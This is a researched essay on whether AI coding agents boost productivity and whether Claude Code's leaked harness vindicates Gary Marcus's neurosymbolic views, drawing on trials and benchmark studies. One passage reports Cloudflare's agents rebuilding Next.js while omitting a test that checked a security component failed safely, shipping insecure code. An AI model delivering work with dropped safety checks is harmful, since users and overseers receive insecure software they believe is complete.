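The best evidence on whether these tools save time comes from a 2025 METR trial, which found that AI slowed developers down by 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant Cursor with a Claude model of the time. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

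The trial was small, and developers chose which tasks to submit. One developer wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have changed how long the tasks took in either group.

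By then the developers' reluctance to work without AI had become a serious problem for the trial. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they were withholding tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If a developer had nine tasks that took 10 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that took 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, AI would save 18 of 110 hours, or about 16%. If the developer withheld the tenth task, the trial would measure no saving.

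METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some developers away. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the missing tasks and people. It started from an overall speedup of 6% and got between 5% and 25% under different assumptions, some of them chosen to favor AI.

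Neither trial measured what happens when a programmer hands over a whole project. A developer who directs several agents may complete more tasks in a week even if no single task goes faster. METR is considering other designs, including one that assigns each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it.

### How much agents do alone

A tool can save its user a lot of time and still be far from the independent engineer that Cognition advertised. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The figure doesn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes, and the roughly one in eight that needed no such help may well be the routine ones.

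The same month, Cross (2026) reported in *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* that Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, did very well on DeepSWE, a benchmark for autonomous coding, scoring 77.9%. The two figures are compatible because a benchmark task comes with a description and a way to check the result, while at a company someone has to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough.

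DeepMind also reported in October that its overall progress had not sped up significantly. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Scientists are still involved under that definition, so his remark doesn't contradict the 88%.

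The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real paid freelance projects, with human reviewers judging whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news item. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, alongside its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

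This is a steep rise on a test that the work in Devin's Upwork video would have needed to pass. But the index covers many kinds of freelance work, including architecture, graphic design and video animation, so it isn't a measure of programming. It suggests that agents are getting much better at delivering finished work, but that the best one still fell short on more than half of the projects in November.

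### Defects, security and jobs

*Let's talk about LLMs*, a post by a web programmer who sees little gain from AI coding tools, draws on two industry reports that the tools' supporters often cite. DORA, Google's research program on software teams, found that teams using more AI delivered changes faster but had more failures and more unplanned repairs. It found no sign that the extra speed made up for the harm. DORA also reported better code quality, but apparently based on what developers believed, and METR's first trial showed that such beliefs can be wrong.

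The other report is from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software companies. In its 2026 data, 70.8% of attempts to merge changes into a project's main version succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years and well below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. Teams also took 13% longer than a year earlier to repair a broken main version. A team that merges five changes a day would have one more breakage per day at a 70% success rate than at 90%. If each took an hour to fix, that would add about 250 hours of repairs a year.

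These figures don't prove that AI code caused the decline, because CircleCI did not assign AI to some teams and withhold it from others. A failed merge also means that the checks caught a fault before it reached customers. Still, both reports are consistent with agents producing changes faster than teams can review and test them.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had AI agents rebuild Next.js, a popular web framework, and also used other agents to review the code and respond to the comments. The first public version could not run the default Next.js application and had security holes. The agents had brought over tests for the features they were copying but missed some of the old tests for failures, including one that checked that a security component failed safely. Marcus and Hamiel had worried about attackers taking over a coding agent, but this product contained unsafe code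 without any such attack.

Evidence on programmers' jobs is harder to interpret. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. This pattern fits the idea that AI was taking over the simple tasks companies used to give beginners. But the fall began more than a year before Devin's launch, when the available tools could do little more than suggest code. At that time, technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising. The researchers compared workers within the same companies to allow for such shocks, and the gap between young and older workers remained. AI may therefore have reduced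 hiring of beginners, but coding agents cannot account for the first part of the decline.

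## Marcus's 2026 praise of Claude Code and the dispute over what it shows

On 11 April 2026, Marcus called Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the LLM, in an article with that title. Eight months earlier he had written that AI agents had mostly been a dud. He credited the advance to the conventional code that Anthropic had put around its LLM, not to scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power to train models. He took that code as proof that AI needs the neurosymbolic approach he had recommended for 25 years.

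### The leaked source code

Marcus could discuss that code because Anthropic had published it by mistake. At the end of March the company released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map, a debugging file that turns a scrambled program back into readable code. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the file and posted more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the release, but by then people had made over 40,000 copies. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes a company statement blaming "human error in release packaging, not a security breach". Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this was the second such leak in just over a year.

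The leak exposed the harness but not the LLM, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Outsiders could read the harness's conventional code but still knew little about how Anthropic had improved the LLM.

Marcus's main evidence was what he called a "3,167 line kernel called print.ts". It has 486 branch points, where the program checks a condition and chooses what to do next, and in places these checks are nested 12 levels deep. Marcus described this as pattern matching. He argued that Anthropic could not trust an LLM to get its patterns exactly right, so it had used IF-THEN rules that the founders of AI "would have instantly recognized".

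In a Hacker News comment, the user mohsen1 gives the same numbers but a more mundane account of them. The 3,167 lines are a single function, `runHeadlessStreaming`, in a file of 5,594 lines. "Headless" means that a script is running Claude Code, with nobody typing into its window. The function handles things such as interruptions, limits on how many requests a user may send, logging in to Amazon's cloud, loading plugins and switching models. mohsen1 called it the worst function in the codebase and thought it should be split into at least eight to ten modules.

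"Kernel" is also the wrong word for `print.ts`, which seems to be mostly the layer that connects scripts to Claude Code's core loop. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, by 0xlumos, places that loop in another file, `query.ts`, which Claude Code uses whether a person or a script gives the instructions.

Marcus linked to an article about the leak, *The Snake That Ate Itself*, which presents the same function as a symptom of bad engineering. It also quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's lead engineer, who said in December 2025 that Claude Code had written all his contributions to the product over the previous 30 days. An LLM may therefore have written much of the symbolic code that Marcus praised. The code is still symbolic, but it doesn't look like a deliberate return to classical AI.

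### Reservations and vindication

Marcus did not think Claude Code was reliable. He wrote that it "ain't perfect, or even close", and in a footnote he called its symbolic code "a mess". He still wanted trustworthy AI to have explicit knowledge, better reasoning and world models, which are internal representations of how things in the world relate and change. He considered neurosymbolic AI only the starting point, as he had in a 2020 article.

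Marcus (2026) was equally cautious about jobs. In *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)*, published in Fortune ten days before the Claude Code post, he told employers to use AI to help their workers, not to replace them. He argued that an AI that can do some of a worker's tasks cannot necessarily do the whole job, and that agents still made silly mistakes, some hard to detect. He thought wider replacement would probably need radical advances that "could be a decade or more away". The article doesn't discuss programmers separately. Marcus also cited the Remote Labor Index, on which agents then completed less than 4.5% of projects. By November the best result was 41.3%.

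On 12 May, Marcus (2026) made a larger claim. He wrote on X that Claude Code combined an LLM with "53 symbolic tools, 500,000 lines of symbolic code", and called its success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". The 500,000 lines are the whole leaked program, including an unreleased virtual pet that the Hacker News user treexs noticed. On 27 May, Marcus claimed more narrowly that the laboratories' use of harnesses vindicated his view that neurosymbolic tools "have to be part of the solution".

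### The case for Marcus's interpretation

Marcus held this position long before he praised Claude Code. His 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, argued that neural networks need a way to handle rules and variables. In a post on X from the first half of 2026, he pointed out that he had written in 2018 and again in 2022 that deep learning would need a neurosymbolic supplement. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues for combining neural networks with symbolic programs because each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

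The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle Marcus discussed in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), illustrates his point. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Herb Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved it by computer in 1957. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves. An LLM that writes out the moves itself, with a 1% chance of error on each, has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of finishing without a mistake. An LLM that can run code needs only to write a program of about ten lines, which gets every move right.

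Coding agents benefit in the same way. A compiler applies the rules of a programming language exactly, and a well-made test gives the same result every time on the same code. An LLM's own prediction of whether its code works will sometimes be wrong. Marcus counts every such tool as symbolic AI, and he is right that tools let LLMs do things they otherwise do badly.

### What the critics dispute

Critics accept that the tools help, but they don't accept that the tools make the system neurosymbolic in any interesting sense. Symbolic AI usually means a program that represents knowledge explicitly and draws conclusions from it. AlphaGeometry, which Marcus also lists, fits that description. Its neural network suggests a new point or line, and a separate program then works out what follows by the rules of geometry. The branches in `print.ts` contain no comparable knowledge about programming. They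 handle cases such as an expired login, as similar code does in most large applications. Khare spent a day reading the source and called it good engineering, not magic, in *The plumbing behind Claude Code*.

Programmers on Hacker News had made the same objection to the 2025 essay. One user argued that the tool is not part of the machine that learns, adding "I don't consider myself to be symbolic, even though I also use python". Another, YuriNiyazov, accused Marcus of first saying that LLMs were the wrong approach and then retreating to the much weaker claim that LLMs need tools. The accusation is unfair, since Marcus had asked for hybrids all along, but the kind of hybrid he described in his 2020 article is much more ambitious than an LLM with a command line.

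The broad definition also covers too much to explain why Claude Code succeeded. Devin was already neurosymbolic by this standard in March 2024, when it had a command line, an editor, a browser and a conventional loop, and it still was when it failed 14 of Answer.AI's 20 tasks. A reader who commented under Marcus's post gave an even earlier example, the simple text matching that OpenAI had used to screen GPT-3's output. If all of these systems are neurosymbolic, something else must explain the difference between them.

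### Changing the model and changing the harness

Marcus wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but "because it is neurosymbolic", a claim that researchers can test. If the harness is the main reason Claude Code is better, a good model should do much worse in a simple harness, and a better harness should improve any model's scores. If the model is the main reason, scores should change a lot when researchers swap the model and much less when they swap the harness.

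Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The last is a useful comparison because it is simple. Its developers describe it as a 100-line agent, and its only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 with mini-SWE-agent, 36 or 37 with Claude Code and 38 with OpenCode. With mini-SWE-agent, the much smaller model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved only 13 to 15.

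Liu and Han also reran the same combinations unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. Typically, 13% of tasks on the hard set changed from pass to fail or back. Swapping the harness also changed the results of 13% of tasks, and swapping the model changed 26%.

Two of their smaller experiments bear even more directly on Marcus's argument. They ran the newer model Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from September 2025, and it solved 34 of the 45 tasks, against 35 or 36 in a release a year newer. A year of work on the harness made no detectable difference. When they removed the command line, so that the model could edit files but not run code, it again solved 34, but wrote roughly twice as much reasoning per task. This suggests that a strong model can sometimes work out by reasoning what it would otherwise check by running a test. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate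 effect, and a model that had memorized some of the fixes would also have less need to run tests.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set, the 642 SWE-bench Pro tasks left after engineers had repaired or removed the faulty ones. With the mini-SWE-agent harness, five models scored between 87.2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 97.5% (Kimi K3). The researchers also ran three of the five in two other harnesses. Scores varied by less than two points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for Inkling. Across these runs, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in results and the harness explained 0.3%. Most of the variation came from the tasks themselves and from chance.

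In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the gap between the best and worst of 12 models in the same harness was 16.8 points. When the model was held fixed, the gap was 4.9 points across five harnesses for one model and 7.2 points across three harnesses for another. A group of 12 will usually have a wider spread than a group of three or five, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the model and the harness had effects of similar size, but with only 50 tasks they could not distinguish most of the differences from zero. They did find that one harness used about 40 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that LLMs process) per solved task as another, which greatly affects cost.

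The best evidence for the harness comes from *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026). Lewis limited a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, to 20,480 tokens. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions alone take up about 16,600 tokens. One version of the harness kept the full record of the work, while the other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, a gain of 17 percentage points, and three other models also improved. Simple rules in a harness can help a lot when a model is short of space, but leading models have much larger windows and would probably gain less.

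The other four studies found these gaps:

| Study | Same harness, different models | Same model, different harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | about 50 points (mini-SWE-agent) | up to 14 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 10.3 points (mini-SWE-agent) | 0.9 to 7.5 points |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 16.8 points | 4.9 and 7.2 points |
| Vats and Golev | 4 to 10 points | 0 to 8 points |

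Most of this evidence counts against Marcus's explanation. If a 100-line harness does about as well as one with half a million lines, the 486 branches in `print.ts` cannot explain why Claude Code is good at programming. His more modest claim is easier to defend, because mini-SWE-agent's command line still lets the model run compilers and tests, and none of the studies tested an LLM without a harness.

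The results also do not prove that scaling caused the improvement. A newer model may be larger, but it may also have better training data or a different training method. Developers now train LLMs on programming tasks that automatic tests mark as passed or failed, so exact tools such as these tests may improve a model before a customer uses it. This would be a better argument for Marcus than `print.ts`, though he did not make it in his post.

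### Whether the paradigm changed

In April 2025 Marcus called for a change of paradigm. A year later he ended his Claude Code post with "The paradigm has changed." By his own account, then, he had nothing to take back, because the laboratories had done what he asked.

The dates make this hard to accept. Claude Code was already on general release, with the same basic design, in August 2025, when Marcus could not see agents succeeding without neurosymbolic AI. He had also already described tool use as neurosymbolic in his essay on o3 and Grok 4. If a harness with tools is the new paradigm, it existed before he complained that it was missing. Since the September 2025 release does about as well as its successor when both use the same model, the improvement after that summer probably came mostly from the models.

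Marcus changed his mind a great deal about how useful coding agents are, but much less about reliability. In an interview at the software-testing conference Bug Bash 2026, summarized in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said that artificial general intelligence still needed better world models and better reasoning about time and space, which he expected to take at least a decade.
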